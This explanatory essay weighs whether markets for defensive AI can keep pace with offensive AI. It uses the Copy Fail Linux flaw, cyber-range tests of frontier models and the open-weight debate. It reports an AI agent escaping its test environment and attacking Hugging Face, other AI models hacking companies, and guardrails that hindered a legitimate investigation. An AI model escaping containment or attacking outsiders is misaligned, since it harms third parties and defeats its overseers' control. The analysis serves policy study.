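# Can competitive markets for defensive AI keep pace with offensive uses?

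## Offensive AI, defensive AI and what keeping pace means

Defensive AI protects computer systems by searching software for weaknesses, watching networks for intruders and helping security staff respond to attacks. Offensive AI helps people break into those systems. Security companies compete to sell defensive AI, and some people argue that this competition will keep defenders ahead of attackers so long as capable AI is widely available. Judging that claim requires knowing how attacks on software work and how good current models are at them. It also requires a definition of "keeping pace" that defenders could fail to meet.

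### The life of a flaw

Many attacks use a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend. One recent vulnerability, Copy Fail, has an unusually well-documented history. The flaw was in the kernel, or core, of Linux, which runs a large share of the world's servers.

Kernel programmers created the flaw in 2017. The security company SecPod traces it to a change meant to make part of the kernel's encryption code more efficient. For almost nine years Copy Fail was a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch because the software's makers don't yet know about it. In March 2026, Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found it with the help of Xint Code, the firm's AI tool for scanning source code. The search took about an hour, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. At this stage AI helps whoever runs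 the search, so an attacker with a similar tool could have found the flaw just as quickly.

An attacker who knows of a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw to attack. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating the skill of finding flaws with that of writing exploits, since a model may be good at the first and poor at the second. The exploit for Copy Fail was a 732-byte script, about as long as a short paragraph, that ran unchanged on different versions of Linux and gave anyone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. AI that writes exploits helps attackers most directly, but defenders can also use exploits to prove to software makers that reported flaws are real.

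Lee reported the flaw privately to the Linux kernel's security team on March 23. The team added a patch, a software change that removes a vulnerability, to the main version of Linux on April 1, and public disclosure followed on April 29, according to the timeline in Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. AI can help defenders draft and test the patch. It can also help attackers, because Linux is developed in public. Anyone who read the April 1 change closely enough, or had a model read it, could in principle have worked out the flaw four weeks before the announcement.

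A patch protects users only after it is installed. Most Linux users get patches from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which has to package the kernel team's change before administrators can install it. Tenable noted that a reliable exploit was already public before some major distributors had shipped an update. On May 1 the US cybersecurity agency added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and gave federal agencies until May 15 to install the patch.

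A system's exposure window runs from when an attacker can first use a vulnerability to when the patch is installed. For an agency that patched on the last permitted day, the window was at least 16 days, counting from the public release of the exploit. It was longer if someone had already derived an exploit from the patch, and longer still if someone had quietly found the flaw in an earlier year.

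Installation is also where AI has so far helped least. An expert group convened by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, wrote in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that AI can readily reduce the steps and time needed to find flaws and write exploits. Checking alerts, coordinating a response and deploying patches are harder to speed up, because several teams have to act together and a careless change can break a working system. For this reason, the group expects AI to favor attackers in the near term, though it thinks AI could favor defenders later.

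Defenders have other options. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre point to hardening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating part of the response. Detection matters even where no patch exists, since a monitoring team may catch an intruder who got in through an unreported flaw.

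### Why one model serves both sides

Anthropic's procedure for finding software flaws with its model Claude Mythos Preview shows how little separates offensive from defensive AI. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* describes how researchers put a program's source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, formed hypotheses, ran the software to test them and produced a bug report with a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. Maintainers can use this report to write a patch, but criminals can also use it to start building an attack.

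*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's model as a general-purpose language model that turned out to be "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The same ability to read code lets a model repair it or attack it. Such skills are usually called "dual-use", as in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025).

Developers try to separate offensive from defensive uses by training models to refuse harmful requests and by monitoring accounts. These safeguards have improved. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a request to analyze an attack looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or from someone planning another attack. In July 2026, staff at Hugging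 Face, a company that hosts AI models, were investigating an attack that an AI system had carried out autonomously. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that American models' guardrails hindered the investigation and that the staff turned to GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Its developer cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies or recall them. These properties made it useful to Hugging Face, but they make open-weight models equally useful to people who intend harm. The National Academies' group concludes that limits on access may delay misuse but are unlikely to last as models spread by this and other routes.

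### Offensive capability in December 2026

The most telling recent measurement comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole intrusion by itself. This one imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building and securing it, and had experts review the design. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but did not do so in this one.

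GPT-6.2 Astra completed the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished; an infrastructure fault cut off the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments and building their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

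A comparison with the spring shows the pace of change. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier and much easier range, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network that the AI Security Institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A different set of tests, run by the security firm Irregular with OpenAI, also shows improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 offensive challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

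Several conditions limit how far the Zero Energy results apply to attacks on real companies. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching and responding, so the runs did not test whether a model could avoid being caught. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, roughly what an intruder with a foothold would have, though they had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The institute still regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

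The cost of finding a path through a hardened network from a favorable starting point has therefore fallen to $168. The network's owner can run the same search first for the same price, but must then close the path, which the $168 does not cover.

Criminals have started to use these abilities too. Booz Allen (2026), a consulting firm, quotes a Google report on one of the first observed cases in which an attacker used a zero-day exploit that investigators believe AI helped write. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used system administration tool. Evidence of AI involvement included an invented severity score and unusually thorough annotations in the code.

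### Three ways to measure keeping pace

The National Academies' group found no widely accepted framework for tracking how well AI performs offensive or defensive tasks, let alone for deciding which side is gaining. There are three plausible ways to measure whether defense is keeping pace.

The number of flaws that defenders find is the easiest to collect, and AI has pushed it up steeply. The exposure window is harder to establish, since it takes dates for both the exploit and the installation. Hardest of all is expected loss: the probability of a successful attack on each system over a stated period, multiplied by the damage it would do, and added up over all systems. In symbols,

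L = Σ pᵢdᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that an attack on system i succeeds during the year and dᵢ is the damage if it does.

The first measure can improve while the other two get worse. Suppose 1,000 companies run the same program. A company has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a breach each day it is exposed to a working exploit, and a breach costs $50,000. Then attackers and defenders both adopt AI tools. Defenders find ten times as many flaws, attackers write exploits much faster, and companies install patches no sooner than before.

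| | Before AI tools | After AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found and patched in a year | 20 | 200 |
| Patched flaws that attackers exploit | 4 | 4 |
| Days from patch to working exploit | 20 | 1 |
| Days from patch to installation | 30 | 30 |
| Exposure window per exploited flaw, in days | 10 | 29 |
| Expected breaches in a year | 4 | 11.6 |
| Expected loss in a year | $200,000 | $580,000 |

Defenders in this example found 180 more flaws, but their customers' expected losses nearly tripled. The example is invented, and it leaves out a real benefit of the search, which is that attackers might otherwise have found some of those flaws first and used them as zero-days. If attackers would have found enough of them, expected loss would fall despite the longer window. The count of flaws is the same whether expected loss rises or falls, so it can't show whether defenders are keeping pace.

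The exposure window can also mislead, though less badly. If companies halved it while attackers used automation to raise the daily chance of a breach fivefold, losses would still be two and a half times as large. Only expected loss accounts for both how often attackers strike and how much they destroy. Formal risk modeling also aims to estimate it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) tries to link what a model can do to the harm that results, and reports tentative results for nine kinds of AI-assisted attack. Its estimates come from a panel of human experts and, as an experiment, from language models acting as experts.

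Defenders keep pace over a period if expected losses from attacks do not rise as a share of the value that depends on the exposed systems while the models available to both sides improve. They are ahead if that share falls. The definition uses a share rather than total losses because an economy that moves more of its business online will lose more to attackers even when each system is as safe as before.

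Nobody can observe expected loss directly. Victims often don't disclose attacks, and a few rare disasters may account for much of the total, so a year with few reported losses is weak evidence that expected loss is low. The exposure window is the component that outsiders can check, using the dates of exploits, patches and installations. If it lengthens and nothing else offsets the change, expected loss rises. The total also doesn't show how losses are distributed. Large banks might become safer while trailing-edge organizations, which have old software, few security staff and slow patching, fall further behind.

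### Staying ahead and buying enough

Whether defenders stay ahead is a separate question from whether society buys the right amount of defense. Suppose AI helps cut a country's yearly losses from $10 billion to $8 billion while the value at stake stays the same. Defenders are ahead, but the country has still bought too little defense if another $1 billion of protection would have prevented a further $3 billion of damage. If cheaper attacks instead raised losses to $12 billion, defenders would have lost ground, but spending more on defense would be wasteful if each extra dollar prevented less than a dollar of harm.

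The right amount of defense spending is the point at which the last dollar prevents a dollar of loss, counting everyone's losses. Markets can miss it because buyers mostly count their own losses. The losses they leave out are an example of an externality, which is a cost or benefit of someone's choice that falls on others and is not reflected in the price. When a company leaves a server unpatched and intruders copy its customers' records, part of the damage falls on customers who had no say in that decision.

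Some kinds of defense are also hard to sell. A public good is something everyone can use without paying, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others, so sellers struggle to charge for it. The fix for Copy Fail was close to a public good. Once the kernel team published its patch, every company running Linux could benefit from Lee's discovery without paying Theori.

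## The argument that competition will keep defenders ahead

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability, will be safest if everyone has it. Computer security is one of his main examples, but his argument is about the balance of power in general, so applying it to security markets takes extra steps.

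### One hacker or everyone

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a "cybersecurity superintelligence", that person could probably get into nearly every computer system, leaving everyone else far less safe. If everyone had one, he says, people would use it to harden and update all systems, making them more secure than they are now. He makes the same argument about lawyers. If only one litigant had a superintelligent lawyer, that litigant would have an unfair advantage even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today.

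The comparison shows that a monopoly on hacking skill would be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that universal access would improve on the present, when nobody has such a monopoly. The analogy with the courts is also loose, because a defendant in a lawsuit learns of the claim and has time to prepare an answer before a judge decides. An intruder chooses the target and the moment, and may be gone before the victim notices. Universal access has the effect Zuckerberg describes only if owners use their AI on their own systems before attackers do.

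He expects defenders to come out ahead partly because they will have more compute, the processing power that runs AI, so they can get more work out of the same models, and sometimes they will have better models too. He also argues that widely used open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, has proved more secure because more people look for vulnerabilities and users can easily upgrade. His recent example is Hugging Face, which turned to an open model after the attack in July. That example supports a narrower point than he draws from it. The staff were investigating a break-in that had already happened, and the intruder was an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment, according to the newsletter Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026).

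The claim about compute goes back at least to July 2024, when Meta released a large open-weight model along with a letter from Zuckerberg. According to Time, he wrote that open models would cause less accidental harm because more people could examine and improve them. As for deliberate misuse, he wrote that governments and large companies "will be able to check bad actors with less compute" so long as everyone had similar generations of models.

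Critics immediately disputed the second claim. Andrea Miotti, who directs the safety group Control AI, told Time that an attacker needs to get lucky only once, while a defender has to get lucky every time. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, said that AI-powered attacks pose a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources. Attackers may well have more compute than defenders in those countries.

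A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg was more guarded, saying that Meta would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced (Fortune, 2025). Meta returned to open releases alongside the 2026 essay. It released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

Even so, Zuckerberg does not leave near-term defense to the market. He proposes that the companies building frontier AI commit engineers to helping the government harden critical infrastructure, and that they share intermediate training checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model, so that officials can find and patch weaknesses early. He also allows that the government might need some period of advantage in using advanced systems. These proposals fit awkwardly with the thought experiment, because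 governments would not need a head start if equal access were enough to make every system safer.

Meta has a commercial interest in the view he defends. It makes most of its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter according to the trade publication PPC Land. It loses little by giving models away, and free models put financial pressure on rivals that sell access to theirs. Fortune (2026) described Meta's renewed focus on open source as a possible attempt to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, notes that the essay's policy requests closely match Meta's interests. They include faster construction of data centers and legal protection for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at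 Anthropic.

Fight for the Future (2026), a digital-rights group that has long campaigned against Meta, agrees that people need capable open-source AI to defend themselves. But it suspects Meta of planning to win the market with free software and then tie users to its services, and it wants as much competition as possible.

### The market argument in six premises

Zuckerberg expects people and businesses with AI agents to check one another as they do in an economy. He does not explain how that would get a patch onto a particular hospital's computers. An argument that runs all the way from equal access to lower losses needs six premises:

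1. With equal AI, defenders' greater resources prevail.
2. Defenders get AI as good as attackers', in time to use it.
3. Those able to defend gain enough from doing so.
4. Buyers reward defenses that work.
5. Defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them.
6. When defense fails, losses correct the market before the harm is irreversible.

If all six hold, defenders should keep pace. The example of a hospital whose patient-record software contains a serious flaw shows why the argument needs each of them.

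Premise 1 fails if closing every way into the hospital's network costs far more than finding one. The hospital could then outspend the criminals and still lose the records. Premise 2 fails if criminals get a powerful model six months before the hospital does. Even if its resources would otherwise be enough, the hospital would spend those months defending itself with weaker tools.

Access to good AI does not guarantee that anyone will pay to use it. Patients bear much of the harm when their records leak, so the hospital and the company that makes its software may both decide that better protection isn't worth the price. If they do, premise 3 fails. If a hospital is willing to pay but can't tell an effective product from a well-advertised one, vendors will do better by spending on advertising than on research, contrary to premise 4.

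Premise 5 can fail even for a hospital that buys the right product, because the fix depends partly on people the hospital doesn't control. The software company has to write a patch, and may first have to wait for a volunteer to repair a component that many programs share. The hospital's staff then have to find a night when they can take the system offline.

If the first five premises held perfectly, the market would never need correcting. No market works that well, so the argument depends on premise 6 to make failures temporary. After a breach, the hospital might change its supplier or patch faster, and other hospitals might copy it. But such corrections can't substitute for the other premises, because they work by restoring one of them, such as buyers' ability to recognize a good product. They also require somebody to connect the loss with its cause.

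That connection is easier to make in some industries than in others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare transport with social media in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. Harm from social media is extremely hard to attribute, and researchers still dispute how much there is. Competition among social media companies did not reward safety, and TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms. Even in transport, correction was slow because people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility in the early decades of the car.

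Investigators can often trace a security breach to a particular flaw in a particular product, but a patient whose stolen details are used in a fraud three years later may never learn who lost them.

The premises also have to hold for the same systems. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five holds for 90% of systems. If the exceptions are scattered at random, all five hold for only about 59% of systems, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If the same systems are the exceptions every time, all five hold for 90%, but the remaining 10% have almost no protection. The exceptions seem likely to cluster in the same organizations, since one with two overworked technicians will probably get new tools late, choose them badly and install patches slowly.

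### How much help competition needs

People who favor wide access to AI disagree about how much competition can do unaided. The boldest view is that it needs no help, and Guillaume Verdon comes closest to holding it. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He debated Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), whose title uses Verdon's online pseudonym. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Verdon argued that broad acceleration is itself the best antidote to monopoly. He was talking about concentrated power, and software can be insecure even if no one monopolizes AI. Applying his view to software flaws still requires defending all six premises.

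A more moderate view is that competition will supply enough defense under suitable rules. A legislature could support premise 3 by making companies pay for the harm their poor security causes others, and premise 4 by requiring vendors to submit their products to independent tests. Companies would still compete to find the cheapest protection, but more of the benefit of good protection would go to those who provide it. Zuckerberg's requests for government help put him closer to this view than his thought experiment suggests, although he asks the government to cooperate with AI companies and is wary of rules that might slow them down.

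Buterin thinks some defense will also need money from outside the market. He calls his position d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than harmful ones, and "decentralized" means doing so without giving central authorities more power. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) criticizes people who want decentralized AI but pay too little attention to defense. He argues that where attackers have the advantage, spreading technology leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, as well as the risk that someone will pose as a protector and then hold on to power permanently. Buterin therefore thinks the benefits of wide access depend on which technologies people build, whereas Zuckerberg expects wide access itself to favor defenders.

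Buterin supports outside funding because the decentralization he wants removes a common source of income. Many businesses make money by controlling something customers need, and a project designed to have no central point of control can't do that. Some companies build successful businesses on open-source software, but other important projects need continuing support, so he considers public-goods funding essential and has proposed several ways to organize it. He also favors some legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over in a catastrophic attack.

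Private investment in defense is still possible. For example, the startup investor Entrepreneur First created a program called def/acc for founders of defensive technology companies. But founders with investors need products they can sell, so such a program is unlikely to produce many people who write free patches for Linux full-time.

Zuckerberg and Buterin disagree about where a balance of power comes from. Zuckerberg believes that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other". In his December 2025 essay "Balance of Power", Buterin argued that economies of scale now outpace the natural forces that used to limit concentration, as CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reported. He called for the mandatory spread of technology as a remedy. If he is right, a market that starts with many competing suppliers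 of AI may not keep them.

### Resilience and its cost

Kapoor and Narayanan also want AI to be widely available, but they put more weight on government. Their central idea is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that the internet made new kinds of attack possible, such as worms that spread from machine to machine and caused billions of dollars in damage. Society responded by improving its defenses rather than restricting access to computers. Software makers improved browsers and operating systems, automated their testing, got better at patching and paid outsiders who reported flaws.

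Proponents also cite automated tools for discovering vulnerabilities as a precedent. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it fail. For years such tools have found flaws on a scale that no unaided person could match, and anyone can download them for free. They became core tools of defense, and defenders could often use them more effectively than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

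This is encouraging, but the comparison with current AI is imperfect. A fuzzer can show that an input crashes a program, but a skilled person then has to work out whether the crash is useful for an attack. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the Astra models carried out a whole intrusion without such a person. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves observe that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of adopting new technology in an organization. Defenders usually have to go through that process.

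They also don't claim that earlier transitions were painless. For a time, they write, attackers were so far ahead that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time. They welcome Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give selected defenders early use of Mythos, and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, but don't think these are enough. They say organizations that can't defend themselves need help testing their systems with AI, and bug bounties should cover more than technology companies' products. These efforts "are not automatic; they require investment and planning".

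So Kapoor and Narayanan's historical argument does not support the view that competition alone is enough. It also depends on governments doing things they have often done badly. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience requires the US government to pass laws, provide money, coordinate its agencies and spread information quickly, and they call its record so far underwhelming. Restricting a few AI companies is politically easier, which they think explains much of its appeal.

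### The transition and harm that can't be undone

Zuckerberg's critics doubt that wide access will lead to a stable balance. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* (2026) that Zuckerberg assumes the law-abiding majority will be able to cancel out criminals, terrorists and hostile states. He notes that strategists spent whole careers working out how to keep nuclear deterrence stable with essentially two players, whereas Zuckerberg's plan has 8.3 billion. Wroe also rejects the analogy with open-source software. Having many users helps to fix accidental flaws, but he is worried about deliberate misuse, and anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards.

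The entrepreneur Steve Blank is pessimistic for a related reason. Blank (2026) argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that a single round of stronger defenses might stop a sudden attack but will fail against attack tools that keep improving exponentially. Defenders' investment would have to grow at the same rate. He hopes that the next generation of AI defenses will create a new equilibrium, and wants governments and security companies to measure the gap between attackers and defenders in the meantime. The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, acknowledges in a 2026 analysis that defenders have adapted to each new kind of attack for three decades. It argues that they could do so because the gap always stayed small enough to close, and that with AI it may not stay that small.

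Defenders have repeatedly caught up in the past, so Zuckerberg can reasonably answer the charge that no equilibrium exists. But Wroe also argues that the world might have to go through a period of "carnage" first, and the historical record doesn't rule that out. Zuckerberg hopes superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Even if that happens in 2035, defenders could fall behind for most of the years before then, and secure code would not restore the records a hospital lost in 2028.

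Newton asks what Zuckerberg would do about "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. His objection challenges premise 6, because buyers can learn from losses only if they survive them and have time to respond. Even survivable disasters are hard to learn from when they are rare. An attack with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and a cost of $10 trillion adds $10 billion to expected annual losses, yet decades would probably pass without one, leaving buyers no such loss to learn from. Most breaches are far smaller and happen often, so Newton's objection doesn't undermine the market argument for ordinary crime. It is strongest against applying the argument to biology, where Zuckerberg makes a partial exception.

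Newton also complains that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who has AI and neglects whether anyone can control it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, made the same criticism to Fortune (2026), noting that AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions. All six premises rest on the assumption that a defender's AI works for the defender. An agent that attacks outsiders during a test becomes another attacker, even though no criminal has acquired it.

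Zuckerberg answers calls for restriction by arguing that restrictions lead to centralization and remove the checks that competing users provide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) raise the opposite worry in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warning that the spread of capable AI hackers would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Alexandr Wang later joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

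Kapoor and Narayanan think restriction would also achieve little. Limits on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To preserve that gap, a government would have to control open-weight models, then perhaps ordinary paid access, and eventually what researchers may publish. Wroe thinks this is a false choice because elected governments can regulate access without reserving AI for themselves and one or two companies.

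A lead of a few months may still help defenders. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead over rival AI developers "incredibly valuable", and a lead over attackers could be valuable too. With Copy Fail, federal agencies had to install the patch less than eight weeks after Lee reported the flaw to the Linux team. If defenders had a powerful new model three months before attackers did, they could report some of the flaws it found and install the patches in that time, provided they had enough staff.

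## The offense-defense balance when both sides have AI

Premise 1 of the market argument is that when both sides have equal AI, defenders win because they have more resources. How much more they need depends on how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. If a hospital must spend 50 cents, it can hold off a gang with a bigger budget than its own. If it must spend $20, even ten times the gang's budget won't be enough.

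### A ratio of costs

Scholars of war call this relationship the offense-defense balance. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker needs a $3 billion army to overcome $1 billion of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1, which favors the defender.

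Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, adapt this definition to other kinds of conflict, including computer security. They replace the capture of territory with any chosen level of success, and invert the ratio so that a higher number means attacking is easier.

Their main point is that the ratio of offensive to defensive spending needed for a successful attack can change as spending grows. An attacker who needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defense may not need $6 million to beat a $2 million one. For example, a country that can afford a wall along only half its border gets little protection, because an invader will go around it. Doubling the budget closes the gap and makes the defense far more than twice as hard to overcome.

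People also use the phrase more loosely. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists damage, coercive power and inconvenience among the things it can refer to, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or desirable. Lohn and colleagues had also shown earlier that estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation vary by a factor of a million. A cost ratio is still the right measure for testing premise 1, which is about resources, but nobody has a reliable figure for it.

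### What happens as both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days shows why equal improvements in AI might help attackers for a while and defenders later. An attacker and a defender search the same software, which contains N flaws. Each finds flaws at random, and each unit of effort turns up one flaw. The defender patches everything it finds, so the attacker gets a usable zero-day only when it finds something the defender missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to hold

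S = A × (N − D) / N

zero-days, as long as neither side has found everything. The table gives S for software with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker searches equally hard | Zero-days if the attacker makes a tenth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.1 |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As the defender gets close to finding every flaw, the attacker keeps finding flaws, but the defender has already fixed most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. In their model, better search tools have the same effect as more effort. If new AI multiplied both sides' finds by five, from 10 flaws to 50, an equally matched attacker would go from 9 zero-days to 25. Further improvement would then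 reduce that number.

A defender with ten times the attacker's resources faces a tenth as many zero-days at every level of search. But the number still rises and falls in the same way as search increases. At its peak, when the defender's search covers half the flaws, the attacker can expect to hold 2.5 zero-days, and one may be enough to get in. So premise 1 can fail even for a defender with a tenfold advantage.

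The later, defensive part of the pattern occurs only if the defender can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast this with a ship that defends itself against missiles. Each interceptor has some chance of missing. If half of them miss and the ship fires one at each incoming missile, 5 out of 10 missiles get through, or 50 out of 100, so more spending on both sides means more hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that trick people for future work, but phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords, seems more like missile attacks than like attacks on flaws. A filter that catches 99% of fake messages lets ten times as many through when criminals send ten times as many, and the defender never reaches a last message to block.

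### The last few percent

Defenders have to fix nearly all the flaws in their software to stop an attacker who needs only one. Suppose an attacker finds 10 flaws at random, and defenders have already fixed a fraction f of all the flaws. The chance that all 10 have been fixed is f¹⁰, so the chance that at least one still works is 1 − f¹⁰. That chance is 99.9% if defenders have fixed half of all flaws, 65% if they have fixed 90%, and about 10% if they have fixed 99%.

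Most of the protection therefore comes from fixing the last flaws, which is also likely to be the hardest work because those flaws will tend to be obscure. The share of flaws a defender needs to fix also rises as attackers improve. If better AI lets the attacker find 100 flaws instead of 10, a defender that has fixed 99% of flaws faces a 63% chance that at least one of those 100 still works. To bring that chance back to roughly 10%, the defender has to fix 99.9%.

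This arithmetic works only if the pool of flaws is finite and small enough for defenders to fix a large share of it. If a program has a million flaws and defenders can fix 10,000, they have fixed 1%, and an attacker who has found ten flaws almost certainly has one that still works. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued similarly in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so finding them does little to disarm attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports Rescorla's conclusion when effort is low.

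Nobody knows how many serious flaws most programs contain, but one way to estimate the number is to compare two independent searches. If the first finds 50 flaws and the second finds 40, with 20 in common, the second has found 40% of the first's flaws. Its 40 flaws are then probably about 40% of the total, which makes the total about 100. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same easy flaws.

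This overlap would help defenders. The calculation assumes that attackers' finds are independent of defenders', but if both sides use similar models, they may find similar flaws. Suppose defenders have fixed only half of all flaws, but these include most of the ones that current models find easily, so each of the attacker's ten finds has a 95% chance of being fixed already. The chance that at least one works then falls from 99.9% to 40%. Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that more correlation would favor the defender. Defenders benefit only if they search in time and with a model at least as good as the attacker's. An attacker with a newer model may find the flaws that the defender's older one missed.

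The calculation also assumes that nobody is adding new flaws. If developers have fixed 990 of a program's 1,000 flaws and an update adds 40 more, the fixed share drops from 99% to about 95%, and the chance that at least one of ten random finds works rises from 10% to 39%. AI could make this worse or better. In CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that the software AI produced on request was generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because models had been trained on huge amounts of badly written code. Schneier expects improvement, and thinks new programs could ship with no easily found flaws if developers use AI to search for them before release. Until then, defenders have to fix flaws faster than programmers and their AI tools create them.

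### A contest across many attack surfaces

Counting flaws leaves out much of what security teams do, such as watching for intruders. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models the whole contest between an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. It starts with a single attack surface, meaning one point at which someone can attack a system, such as an email server. The probability of a breach there is

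q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

Here, a is the amount of AI the attacker deploys and d is the amount the defender deploys. Without AI on either side, the probability is q₀. The function h(a) measures how much AI strengthens attacks. It starts at 1 and rises by less with each extra unit. The function δ(a) measures how effective each unit of defensive AI is, and it falls as the attacker deploys more AI. The defender's capacity to process signals, such as reports of suspicious logins, is s.

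AI therefore helps the attacker both by strengthening attacks and by weakening defenses. An attacker can use AI to evade good detection, or to flood a team that is good at sorting alerts with more of them. To illustrate both effects with invented numbers, suppose the breach probability starts at 10% and the defender deploys AI worth 2 in the term δ(a)·d·s.

| | Calculation | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|
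| Neither side uses AI | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) | 10% |
| Only the defender uses AI | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 3) | 3.6% |
| The attacker's AI doubles the strength of attacks | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9 × 3) | 6.9% |
| The attacker's AI also halves the effect of the defender's AI | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9 × 2) | 10% |

In this example, the defender pays for AI and faces the same probability of a successful attack as before. Without the AI, the stronger attacks would have raised that probability to about 18%.

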